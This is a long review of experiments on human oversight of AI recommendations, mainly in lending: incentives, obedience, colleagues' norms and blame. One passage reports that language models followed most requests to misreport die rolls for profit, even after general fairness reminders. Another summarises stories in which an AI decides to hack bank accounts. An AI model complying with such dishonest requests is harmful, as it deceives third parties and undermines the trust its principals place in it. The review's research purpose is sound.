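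A different payment scheme could separate self-interest from loyalty to the employer. Suppose the lender received a fixed fee and the repayment went to a bank. A selfish lender would then have no reason to care who repaid more, but a loyal one still would. The researchers could then tell half the lenders that the bank wanted profit and the other half that it wanted equal treatment. The difference between the two groups' lending decisions would measure how much the employer's wishes mattered.

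In the questionnaire, the professionals slightly preferred fairness to efficiency. This does not contradict what they said in the interviews, because the question was about their own priorities in the experiment, and an overseer who values fairness can still defer to a manager who does not.

Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that people may give interview answers that make them look good, or that they think researchers want to hear. This makes the banker's remark about making money more believable, since it was not a flattering thing to tell the European Commission. Saying that one would follow company policy is a safer answer. The researchers do not compare the 13 interviewees' answers with their individual choices in the experiment, and they could not have observed any of them under pressure from a real employer.

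### How an interview finding came to look experimental

In March 2024, EU Policy Lab said the interviews and workshops shed light on bias awareness, perceptions of fairness and ethical norms, but did not mention company interest. Later that year, in the abstract of the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues wrote that participants put their company's interests first "in case of conflict". They base this claim on the interviews and workshops, but in a table near the end of the paper they state it as a general claim about "overseers".

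The 2025 report does the same. Its detailed results describe what "some participants" said, but its executive summary presents this as what participants "generally" did. A list of main findings then states that overseers "often conform to AI biases" that suit their organisation, without mentioning the interviews. The abstract mentions the interviews but gives only the experiment's sample size, 1,411. The European Commission reproduces this abstract on its project page, beginning with the words "This large-scale study".

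In its January 2025 article, EU Policy Lab wrote that professionals "often prioritised company interests over fairness", and that the interviews and workshops "echoed" the experiment. The experiment had not tested company interest, though readers could reasonably conclude from the article that both methods had produced the same result. The researchers had also published no count that could support "often". The website Pulse-Z also attributes the claim about company goals to the interviews and workshops. It adds that people "often blindly follow" AI recommendations, which the experiment did not find.

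By September 2025, the link to the interviews had almost disappeared. The EDPS describes "field experiments" with 1,400 professionals, along with interviews and workshops. Right after the experiment's main result, it adds that employees tended to put the company first, "whether these interests were implicit or explicit". The researchers did not compare employees who were given explicit company goals with employees who had to infer them, though this wording suggests they did. "Field experiments" is also misleading, because the professionals took part in an online exercise, not at their own workplaces.

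The EDPS uses the finding to argue that an organisation's culture or strategy can undermine human oversight. Its Robodebt example supports that argument better, because the staff who processed those debt notices had real managers and performance targets.

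## How pay, targets and the wording of goals change the choice

In the interviews, professionals said they would follow their employer, but they did not say what would change their minds. Experiments on pay, feedback and the wording of goals provide some evidence on this.

### A simple model of the choice

The model below is only an illustration, and its figures are invented. Suppose a loan officer has noticed that a profitable recommendation is unfair. He accepts it anyway if:

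bG + k > pF + m

G is the bank's gain from the unfair decision, and b is the share of it that reaches him through a bonus or commission. The personal burden of an override is k, which includes the time it takes to justify one or an awkward talk with his manager. The other terms favor an override. Of these, p is the chance that someone detects the unfairness, F is the penalty he would then face, and m is the moral cost, or what he would pay to avoid doing something he thinks is wrong.

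Under the model's offer, the woman would pay 12%, while a man with the same record would pay 9%. The bank would gain €300, of which the officer's 2% share is €6. Overriding the offer would cost him €20 in time and trouble. If he accepts it, he faces a 1% chance of a €1,000 penalty, which he counts as €10, and a moral cost of €12. He accepts because the bonus and the trouble he avoids total €26, more than the €22 total for the expected penalty and moral cost. He would override the offer if the bank scrapped his bonus (€20 against €22), halved the trouble of overriding (€16 against €22) or doubled the chance of detection (€26 against €32).

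Most of the pressure on the officer in this example comes from the trouble of overriding the model, so an officer on a flat salary might also let the offer through. But the same trouble protects applicants when the model is fair. If the officer overrode the fair model on a loan that the bank expects to lose €100 on, he would gain €2 but still face the €20 of trouble, so he lets the loan through. If a bank makes overrides easier, its officers will override both unfair and fair decisions more often.

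Targets can make a single decision worth far more to the officer than his usual share. Suppose each officer gets €500 if the branch reaches its monthly margin, and on the last day it is €300 short. If the 12% offer would close that gap, it is worth €500 to him, more than the bank earns from it. Speed targets affect k. If he has to clear 96 files a day, writing a 15-minute memo to justify an override takes the time he needs for three of them. Robodebt's managers put their staff under this kind of pressure.

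### How much evidence an overseer needs

So far, the officer has known that the recommendation is unfair, but usually he can only suspect it. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) approaches this problem with signal detection theory, a way of analysing judgments that people make on imperfect evidence. An overseer may miss an unfair recommendation because he lacks the sensitivity to tell it from a fair one, or because he suspects it is unfair but wants stronger evidence before he acts. The amount of evidence he requires is his response criterion.

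Langer and colleagues' argument is conceptual. They also point out that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can call an override right or wrong. Jakob (2026), in *Detecting Gender Discrimination*, applied the theory to data on how people judge whether gender discrimination has occurred, but they were not judging an AI's outputs.

Suppose each file looks more or less suspicious to the officer. Unfair recommendations look more suspicious on average than fair ones, but some fair ones look more suspicious than some unfair ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, a unit of how widely the impressions vary. If it is zero, he can't tell the two kinds apart and is guessing. Sensitivity depends partly on what he can see, and Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely. An officer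 who sees one file at a time can't compare the woman's 12% with the man's 9%, even if he wants to be fair.

The best criterion depends on how common unfair recommendations are and on what each kind of mistake costs:

criterion = [(1 − q)/q] × [cost of a needless override / cost of a miss]

Here q is the share of recommendations that are unfair. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a fuller version, which adds the benefit of deciding a case correctly to the cost of getting it wrong. If one recommendation in ten is unfair and both mistakes cost the same, the criterion is 9, so the officer should override only if what he sees is at least nine times as likely to come from an unfair recommendation as from a fair one.

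The table applies the formula to three officers who each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are unfair. All three have a sensitivity of 1.5.

| Costs the officer faces | Criterion | Unfair recommendations caught | Fair recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes cost the same | 9 | 24 of 100 | 12 of 900 |
| A needless override costs three times as much | 27 | 7 of 100 | 1 of 900 |
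| A miss costs nine times as much | 1 | 77 of 100 | 204 of 900 |

The officer who catches 7% of unfair cases is as good at spotting unfairness as the one who catches 77%, though he may look careless or prejudiced. The two face different consequences for being wrong, and the employer largely controls those consequences. If a manager questions every override but nobody hears about the unfair cases officers miss, they will learn to wait for overwhelming evidence before overriding.

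Pushing officers towards the bottom row also makes them override more fair recommendations. The officer in that row needlessly overrides about 23% of them, and nearly three-quarters of all his overrides are mistakes. Better information would help officers catch more unfair recommendations with far fewer needless overrides. If it raised sensitivity from 1.5 to 2.5, an officer who weighs both kinds of error equally would catch 64 of the 100 unfair recommendations and needlessly override only 15 of the 900 fair ones.

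A bank that knows both rates can find out which problem it has. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* converts each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, then subtracts the false-alarm value from the catch value to get sensitivity. A catch rate of 77% becomes 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 23% becomes −0.75, so sensitivity is 1.5. The officer who catches only 7% also has a sensitivity of 1.5, so training him to recognise discrimination would be the wrong remedy.

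Officers can also raise a concern with the person whose decision it is, rather than accept or override. The same work recommends this when something looks wrong but breaks no written rule. Raising a concern needlessly does less harm than overriding needlessly, so an officer could do it on weaker evidence.

The formula also implies that an officer may miss most of a good model's unfair recommendations. If only one recommendation in 100 is unfair and costs are equal, the criterion rises to 99, and an officer with a sensitivity of 1.5 catches about 1% of the unfair ones. He is not being negligent, because almost every suspicion is a false alarm when unfair recommendations are this rare.

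### Paying people to check

Paying people to stay attentive also gets expensive when errors are rare. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a person who checks an AI's work and catches more of its errors the harder he tries. If his pay depends only on whether the final answer is right, the cost of getting him to make any effort grows without limit as the AI improves. The paper builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, who call a version of this problem the human–AI contracting paradox.

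A bonus for right answers has to be larger to make checking worthwhile when the AI makes fewer errors. Suppose, as a rough example, that a check takes €1 worth of effort and catches three-quarters of errors. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, checking makes a right answer 7.5 percentage points more likely, so the bonus has to be at least €13.33. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the bonus has to be at least €133, and nearly all of that money rewards people for answers the AI got right without them.

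According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, managers may respond by delaying better AI, by relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. They can also plant cases with a known fault and pay people for catching them. The employer can then decide how often a fault appears.

Weak incentives can also lead people to accept advice that they know is worse than their own judgment. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that someone who wants to maximise his earnings will accept an AI's answer when:

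chance the AI is right ≥ chance he is right − effort / (reward + penalty)

Suppose an overseer earns €1 for a right answer, loses €1 for a wrong one, and spends 20 cents' worth of effort working out his own answer. If he would be right 80% of the time, he will accept an AI that is right only 70% of the time. Better explanations or training in the AI's limits wouldn't change this, because he already knows that he is the better judge. A bonus for right answers he works out himself could change it, and would have to be 25 cents to cover his effort.

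Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, then chose whether to accept that answer or identify the picture themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they identified the picture themselves. The last group earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they identified the picture themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

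| Pay scheme | Pictures on which people accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy on all pictures | Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus for solving | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus on every picture | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses sharply reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, and the drop is far too large to be due to chance. Overall accuracy changed by only about one percentage point. Holstein and colleagues report that these accuracy differences were also statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with such small effects in groups of 60 people.

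One reason accuracy barely moved is that some people chose "solve" and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Participants chose "solve" and gave the AI's answer 45% of the time when every picture carried a bonus, against 17% without a bonus. Some of this was probably honest agreement, since people who solve more pictures will match the AI more often. But participants also wrote that they had done it for the money. A bank that paid officers for each "independent review" could likewise expect more reviews that only repeat the AI's answer.

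Targeting the bonus worked better, but people with the targeted bonus reported a higher mental load than those without a bonus and got through fewer pictures (23.6 on average against 25.4). They also accepted the AI's answer less often on pictures that the AI was better at judging.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, likewise recommend automating cases where the AI is confident and leaving uncertain ones to humans. They found that people made less effort when they saw a confident prediction. Their recommendation makes sense when the aim is accuracy, but it could work badly for fairness. A pricing model may be very confident that a woman will accept 12%, and under either approach her offer would get the least human attention.

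Bonuses for accuracy don't always work either. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus barely changed human raters' overall accuracy. It was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it for unaided raters, and 73.3% and 72.4% for raters who had an AI's help with searches and evidence. Neither difference was statistically significant, although unaided raters with a bonus did better on items the model had got wrong. The researchers ran the assisted tests with a bonus a week later, so the comparison is imperfect.

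Some people will even pay to intervene. In *Human Oversight and Aversion to AI Redistributive Decisions* (Paoli, 2025), a human or an AI decided how to divide workers' earnings. Reviewers, who got no share of the money, could then pay to learn more and revise the division. They intervened about 33% of the time, and no more often when an AI had made the decision than when a human had. In the acceptance model, they paid k because m was greater.

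In *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions*, a follow-up registered in August 2026, Paoli (2026) sets the fee for intervening at $0.30 and tells reviewers whether luck or performance decided who earned more. Every reviewer faces the same fee, so the study will not show how quickly people stop intervening as the fee rises.

None of these pay experiments involved discrimination against a group. They show that money can change how people use an AI, but they do not show what happens when a bonus rewards an unfair decision.

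### When fairness and profit point the same way

Paying for accuracy can reduce discrimination if the discriminatory recommendations are also mistakes. Luong, Kumar and Lang (2021), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Decision-making in Organizations*, asked 63 business students to act as loan officers. The students reviewed ten applications in each of ten rounds. The applications were real ones from the lender LendingClub, so the researchers knew which loans had gone bad.

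Luong and colleagues randomly labelled half the applicants Purple and half Orange, to keep the students' feelings about real groups out of the results. For 35 students, the AI rejected 60% of the good Purple loans but only 20% of the good Orange ones. It also approved 60% of the bad Orange loans and 20% of the bad Purple ones. For the other 28 students, all four of the AI's error rates were 20%.

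Students gained $0.20 for each correct decision and lost $0.40 for each bad loan they approved. Rejecting a good loan didn't affect their pay. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their decision. After each round they learned how the loans had performed and how often they and the AI had been right.

Part of the AI's bias carried over into the students' decisions. The gap in wrongful rejections between Purple and Orange applicants was 8 percentage points larger with the biased AI than with the unbiased one. The AI's own gap was 40 points, so about a fifth of it reached the final decisions. Students with the biased AI also made about $6,036 less per round for the lender.

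But they improved with practice. In the last five rounds, they averaged $4,546 more per round than the biased AI would have made alone, and Luong and colleagues report that these students also reduced its bias. Students with the unbiased AI made $2,395 less per round than their AI would have made alone, so human intervention helped only when the model was poor.

The students don't seem to have been trying to correct an injustice. They rated the biased AI's equal treatment of applicants at 4.8 out of 7 and the unbiased AI's at 5.1, a difference that could easily be chance. But they trusted the biased AI less, probably because the results after each round showed how often it was wrong. Nine other students, who used the biased AI with extra time, rated its equal treatment at 4.1. Extra time may help people notice bias, but nine students are too few to be sure.

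The biased AI was right 60% of the time and the unbiased AI 80%, so part of the $6,036 cost came from lower accuracy and would have arisen even if the AI had treated both groups alike. Since the colours were random, favouring Orange applicants as a group could never have been profitable.

The experiment therefore matches the case where a model rejects the creditworthy woman for her nationality and the bank gains from an override. It provides little evidence about cases where unfairness is profitable. In the Joint Research Centre study, professionals who followed the discriminatory AI would have earned more than those who followed the fair one. Ten rounds of feedback on earnings might have led them to trust the discriminatory AI.

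### Vague goals and dishonest requests

The way an employer words a task can also change the moral cost in the acceptance model. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 13 experiments with over 8,000 people. In the first two studies, participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting all sixes earned 60.

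Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine do it and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

| Method | How a participant could cheat | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | Report a false number | About 95% |
| Writing rules | Tell the machine to report, say, a one as a six | About 75% |
| Choosing examples | Train the machine on data with inflated reports | About 50% |
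| Setting a broad goal | Turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. A person who turns a dial towards profit can get the machine to lie without telling it to. The results were very similar whether people had to use the machine, as in the first study, or could choose to report the rolls themselves, as in the second.

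The 15% figure probably understates how honest people were. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have had a 14% chance of being counted as honest. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, so the strict definition can't account for the whole effect.

In later studies, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, a similar share to that with written rules. In the die-roll task, participants did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. The difference was small in a task about declaring income for tax, where on average they intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and people 85.0%. Vague instructions seem to be a greater danger than having a machine carry them out.

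Setting a goal for a machine is only partly like overseeing one. Köbis's participants acted before the machine had done anything, and cheating on the die rolls harmed no particular person. A loan officer sees a specific price for a specific woman, which makes it harder to claim he didn't know. But the bank chose the model's goal, so he can tell himself the decision was never his. Accepting the offer also takes one click and doesn't require him to say anything false.

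The findings apply more directly to the people who set a model's goals and limits in advance. If a bank's risk committee tells a pricing model to maximise margin, the model may charge women more even though no one on the committee asked for that. The committee would probably refuse to write down the instruction "charge women 12% and men 9%".

Köbis and colleagues also recruited people to carry out other participants' instructions, which is closer to the officer's role. These people earned more if they complied, yet they followed about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 followed roughly 60% to 95% of such requests. The human refusals suggest that moral objections can outweigh a small payment, though none of these people risked losing a job.

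The researchers then added warnings to the models' instructions. In the die-roll task, the three newer models still usually complied after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. The most effective warning was that they were "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances", and it worked best at the end of the user's message. The researchers did not test whether human overseers also respond better to a specific ban than to a general principle.

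### Fear of lawsuits

An employer who fears a penalty may become fairer, or may stop using the AI that attracts attention. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, surveyed American adults with management experience, about 500 in each of two studies. The participants played executives deciding whether to adopt AI for hiring and for small-business loans. Men made up 71% of the candidates the hiring software recommended. The lending software charged Latinx and African-American borrowers slightly higher interest than white borrowers.

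In the first study, some managers read an opinion article arguing that AI bias is unavoidable, others read one arguing that algorithms can still be less biased than people, and the rest read neither. Managers who read that bias is unavoidable recommended the AI less strongly than those who read neither article, by 0.28 standard deviations. They also thought a lawsuit or bad publicity was more likely, by 0.19 standard deviations.

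Cowgill and colleagues conclude that telling managers bias is unavoidable leads them to abandon AI for human review, but the figures in their appendix support a weaker claim. When managers had to answer yes or no, those who read that bias is unavoidable were not significantly less likely to adopt the AI than those who read nothing, and the increase in expected lawsuits was only marginally significant. On both questions, the differences between readers of the two articles were clearer.

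Information about the existing process, in which people made decisions with greater disparities than the AI's, had a larger effect than either article. Managers who saw this information recommended the AI 0.65 standard deviations more strongly and expected fewer lawsuits. Managers also expected fewer lawsuits when they imagined that engineers had spent six months working on the bias.

In both cases, rejecting the AI would have left applicants with the more unequal process. Cowgill and colleagues note that human judgments are harder to audit, so a company that returns to them may reduce its legal risk without treating people more equally. In the acceptance model, a higher penalty does little to make decisions fairer if the employer can make detection less likely by returning to human decisions that nobody checks.

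## Instructions from above, social norms and blame

A bank can influence its loan officers without changing their pay. A manager can tell them to follow the model. They may also notice that everyone else at the branch accepts the model's offers, or work out who will be blamed if an applicant complains. The professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed said they would follow company policy. Several experiments test how people respond to these kinds of pressure.

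### Obedience and displaced responsibility

In 1963 the psychologist Stanley Milgram published an experiment in which a researcher told 40 men to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The men did not know the shocks were fake, and 26 of them continued to the highest level. The psychologist Albert Bandura later used the term "displacement of responsibility" to describe one way people can do harm on orders without condemning themselves. They see their actions as the will of an authority and hold that authority responsible for the result.

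A loan officer might charge a woman 12% interest because a model recommends it and, if that is wrong, blame the model or whoever bought it. *Understanding how algorithmic injustice leads to making discriminatory decisions* (Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, 2024) tested this explanation on 122 managers. Unjust recommendations from an algorithm led the managers to discriminate, and they did not feel guiltier for it.

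This fits Bandura's account, but Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh also found that displacement of responsibility did not change how strongly the unjust advice affected managers' decisions or how guilty they felt about discriminating. If managers had discriminated because they could pass the responsibility to an authority, both should have depended on how far they did so.

The influence of the unjust advice depended on how much managers trusted the results of data analytics. Perhaps they followed the advice because they believed it, which is closer to automation bias than to obedience. The experiment did not find that displacement changed the advice's influence, but with 122 managers it could easily have missed such an effect, because showing that one factor changes the effect of another takes far more people than showing the effect itself.

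Managers do sometimes take unfairness into account. *Ethics in the Age of Algorithms* (Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, 2025), by the same researchers, examined promotion recommendations that were unfair to women. Managers judged these recommendations less fair, which affected whether they accepted them. How strongly managers reacted depended on their moral identity, or how important being a moral person is to their view of themselves.

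### Orders from a human and from an AI

An officer can decline a recommendation more easily than an order from his boss. Four online experiments with 1,701 participants tested how far people follow discriminatory orders and whether it matters if the orders come from a human or an AI boss.

In the first experiment, participants played a human-resources officer at a company in financial trouble. They had to cut the salary of Jamie Williams, a 28-year-old assistant who earned $38,500 and was raising a two-year-old alone. After they proposed a cut of up to $5,000, their boss told them to make it $4,151, because a single parent would probably miss more work. They then made a final decision. The boss was either Alex Davie, a senior HR specialist, or an AI program called CompNet. Both had the same power over the participant's evaluations, promotions and raises.

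The researchers measured how far people moved from their own figure towards the boss's. For example, someone who first proposed cutting $1,000 would cut about $1,977 after moving 31% of the way, or about $1,756 after moving 24%.

| Experiment | Movement towards a human boss's figure | Movement towards an AI boss's figure | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary cut, written order | 31% | 24% | 0.24 |
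| Salary cut, spoken order, two kinds of AI | 37% | 27% for both | 0.29 for both |
| Salary cut, spoken order, two kinds of human | 42% if capable and empathetic, 26% if not | 27% | 0.44 for the capable human, about zero for the other |
| Bonus for a partner | 40% | 29% | 0.29 |

The last experiment used real money. Participants recommended a bonus of up to $1 for a partner, whom the researchers described as an unemployed single parent. The boss then told them to give only 8 cents, saying that single parents of young children are often tired or distracted. Participants believed this would reduce a real person's earnings, but they still followed the human boss more than the AI boss.

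The researchers thought people might obey humans more than AI because they see humans as having more of a mind, meaning a greater ability to think, plan and feel. The evidence is mixed. People obeyed a human boss no more than an AI when he was described as poor at planning and lacking empathy, though they may simply prefer to take orders from a competent boss. When an AI was described as powerful and able to feel emotions, people credited it with more mind but did not obey it more. They still thought it had less mind than a human, so the description may not have gone far enough.

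Everyone in these experiments received a discriminatory order, so the results cannot show whether people resist an AI boss because its order is unethical or because they dislike taking any orders from an AI. Some participants who appeared to obey may instead have been using the boss's figure as information. A participant who did not know how large a normal salary cut was could have taken $4,151 as a hint. In the bonus experiment, participants expected to earn up to 20 cents more if their recommendation matched their partner's performance, which gave them a reason to rely on the boss's prediction.

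For a loan officer, the more relevant comparison may be between a model that recommends a price and a manager who tells him to accept it. The manager might persuade officers who would have resisted the model. This seems most likely with officers who usually obey superiors without argument, since the first experiment's analysis predicted an especially large gap between human and AI bosses for people like them. But no participant in the experiments heard the same instruction first from an AI and then from a human.

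*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) found no gap in compliance between a human's rule and an AI's when the rule was harmless and unenforced. Its 977 American participants saw 20 coins on a screen, each worth 10 cents, which disappeared at one per second. They could press "Stop" at any time and keep the remaining coins. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus, which happened after 12 seconds, so following it cost them $1.20. The researchers told half the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half that another user of their recruitment platform had.

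About 64% of people in each group followed the rule. The researchers also ran a test to rule out a meaningful difference, and concluded that any gap was smaller than 6.7 percentage points.

This result is compatible with the salary experiments, because the human in the coin task was a stranger with no power over anyone's career, and obeying the rule hurt only the person who obeyed it. The result shows that many people will give up money to follow a pointless rule, even without a boss or a penalty. Bank officers who never expect anyone to check might likewise follow an instruction to "follow the model unless there is a clear error."

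### What colleagues do and approve of

Suri and colleagues also asked people whether they would follow the rule if different shares of other participants followed it, or disapproved of breaking it. Participants' answers could affect their pay.

| What participants supposed about others | Would follow ChatGPT's rule | Would follow the human's rule |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20% disapprove of breaking it | 44% | 44% |
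| More than 80% disapprove of breaking it | 74% | 80% |
| At most 20% follow it | 44% | 47% |
| More than 80% follow it | 66% | 70% |

Other people's disapproval had a somewhat larger effect than their behaviour. When asked about disapproval, more than a third of people said they would follow the rule whatever others thought, and about one in six said they would never follow it. People who felt closer to the rule setter, whether ChatGPT or a human, were more willing to comply at every level of others' disapproval or compliance.

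The questions may have exaggerated the influence of other people's opinions. Someone who answers five versions of a question that differ only in what others think can easily guess that those opinions are supposed to matter. The questions also state what others think, while an officer at work has to find out. If his colleagues approve the 12% offers without comment because each assumes the others see no problem, he may conclude that they find the price acceptable.

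Fear of regret is one reason to copy colleagues. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked people to imagine that they had just joined a consulting firm and could get help with a market analysis from an AI tool or a senior analyst. In some versions they noticed which option their colleagues usually chose, and in others which one their manager usually chose. The story then told them which option they had picked and that the client disliked the report. Participants rated how much they regretted the decision.

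People felt more regret when they had gone against the usual practice. They also felt more regret after using the AI than after asking the analyst, though this difference was smaller when using AI was normal at the firm. Kornowicz and colleagues had expected the manager's example to produce more regret than coworkers' example, but they found no significant difference.

An officer who expects this regret has a reason to do what the rest of the branch does. If he accepts the model's offers like everyone else and one goes wrong, he can tell himself that anyone would have done the same, but if he overrides an offer and loses the customer, he was the one who acted differently. But the participants in the vignette made no choices themselves, so their regret cannot show how much they would have changed their behaviour to avoid it. The report in the vignette was also only poor, and an officer might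 feel quite differently about a decision that was unfair to someone.

### Less outrage when an algorithm discriminates

An officer's expectation of blame depends partly on how other people judge discrimination that involves an AI. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies on gender discrimination in hiring, which found that people felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. In the first, 240 Americans read about either an HR specialist or an algorithm that rated résumés from one to five stars and discriminated against women. The story drew on a hiring algorithm that Amazon had built and then scrapped.

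According to Bigman and colleagues, people react less strongly to algorithmic discrimination because they don't think an algorithm is prejudiced. People were also less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm rather than their employees reduced gender inequality. Moritz and Wehner (2026), in *Justice Evaluations of Algorithmic Management*, likewise found that people judged algorithmic discrimination less negatively than human discrimination. Their participants associated algorithmic discrimination with biased data and opacity, and human discrimination with favouritism.

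These reactions could weaken an employer's fear of a scandal. In the acceptance model, the bank would expect a smaller penalty for the same 12% offer if the public blamed an algorithm for it. But the studies by Bigman and colleagues compare discrimination by an algorithm with discrimination by a human, and both are involved when an officer approves a model's offer. The bank may prefer to attribute the decision to the officer, who may prefer to attribute it to the model.

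### Who gets the blame when a human and an AI work together

People tend to hold a person more responsible for a team's mistake when their teammate is an AI than when it is another human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) showed this in four experiments with 1,801 people, reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member had caused the mistake. Participants rated the human's responsibility from 0 to 100, either imagining themselves in that role or judging someone else.

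| Mistake | Person judged | Responsibility with an AI teammate | Responsibility with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsification and irresponsible lending | Someone else | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| Filing error | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Irresponsible lending | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discrimination, later experiment | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |
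| Discrimination, later experiment | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In the later experiment on discrimination, people judged themselves about nine points more leniently than others. Working with an AI cancelled out this leniency, so people with an AI teammate held themselves about as responsible as they held someone else who worked with a human.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the pattern to perceived autonomy. People see an AI as limited by its programming and role, so they assume that the human was the one who could have acted differently. One of the experiments supported this explanation. Another found that seeing the AI as having less of a mind did not account for the effect.

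*Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports similar reactions in three experiments on recruitment. More than 400 managers considered whether to use sensitive personal information about candidates. They took more responsibility for a possible ethical breach when an algorithm recommended using the information than when the HR department did. In scenarios without an ethical breach, the source of the recommendation made no difference.

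*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?*, a 2022 research summary from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that AI input diffuses users' perceived responsibility for racial bias. The two findings seem to conflict, but they can both be true if any adviser reduces the blame on the person who decides, and an AI reduces it less than a human would.

In an experiment by Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, participants could pay to punish others who had behaved selfishly. Participants punished selfish people less if those people had been advised to be selfish than if they had received no advice, and more if they had ignored advice to be generous. They considered selfish people more responsible after AI advice than after human advice, but did not punish them more.

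In lending, this would partly excuse the officer for approving an unfair recommendation, though no more than a colleague's advice would. It would also make it riskier for him to override a fair model to discriminate. Both effects depend on someone finding out what the model recommended, so a bank that does not record the recommendation with the final decision would lose the evidence.

Blame also depends on who carries out the act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read stories in which either a human told an AI to make money or an AI told a human to, and the one who was told independently decided to hack bank accounts. Participants blamed the hacker more, whether it was the human or the AI. By the same logic, an officer whose click sends out the 12% offer might expect more blame than one who fails to stop it within ten minutes.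 But the stories did not involve an overseer, and people may judge someone more harshly if stopping the system was his job.

### Whether blame changes what people do

People who expect blame may look for someone to share it with. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested this in *Managerial advice-taking* by asking 143 managers in German-speaking countries to forecast a company's sales of walking aids. An adviser, either a marketing expert or an AI, gave them a forecast that the researchers had deliberately made poor. The managers earned more if they corrected it well. If their final forecast was off by more than 10%, they had to write the company's board a justification of at least 200 characters.

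The researchers told some managers that they would not have to justify anything if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged, however wrong it turned out to be. These managers could therefore blame the adviser.

| Adviser | Average change to the forecast if managers could not blame the adviser | Average change if they could |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| AI | 5.2% | 6.0% |

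Managers corrected a human expert's poor advice less when they could blame him, but being able to blame an AI made little difference to how much they corrected its advice. Aschauer and colleagues conclude that managers prefer to share responsibility with humans, but the difference between the human and AI results was just short of statistical significance. Only 23 managers had a human expert they could blame, so a few unusual answers could have had a large effect.

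The arrangement resembles a bank that requires a memo for overriding the model's advice but not for accepting it. These managers did not defer to the AI, even though one might expect officers at such a bank to defer to the model. However, a justification took only a few sentences to an imaginary board. When managers could blame the AI, those who felt comfortable interacting with it changed its forecast by 4.5% on average, compared with 6.9% for the others. If that result holds up in a larger group, bank officers may find it easier to blame an AI that talks like a colleague.

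Software can also make overseers feel less responsible by limiting their choices. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather, with seven seconds to respond to each. An AI greyed out whichever of the six possible actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some people with all six and others with four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

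People with only one action available felt less responsible for the crash, and felt they had done less to cause it, than people with two, four or six actions, who did not differ significantly from one another. Everyone could also reject all the available actions, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues think rejecting them all hardly counted as a real choice because doing nothing could not save the drone.

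People with only one action also made better decisions in the first nine emergencies, because the action the AI left them was always the right one. An officer whose screen only lets him confirm the model's price would have no correct option if the price was unfair. He might feel little responsibility for the unfair price, but the lending experiments suggest that others would still hold him responsible.

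### Which evidence comes from overseers

The evidence on blame is the most direct. The drone study put people in the position of an overseer and measured how responsible they felt. The forecasting study let managers change an AI's output and measured how much they corrected inaccurate advice. Neither study tested whether an officer who expects blame is more likely to override an unfair recommendation.

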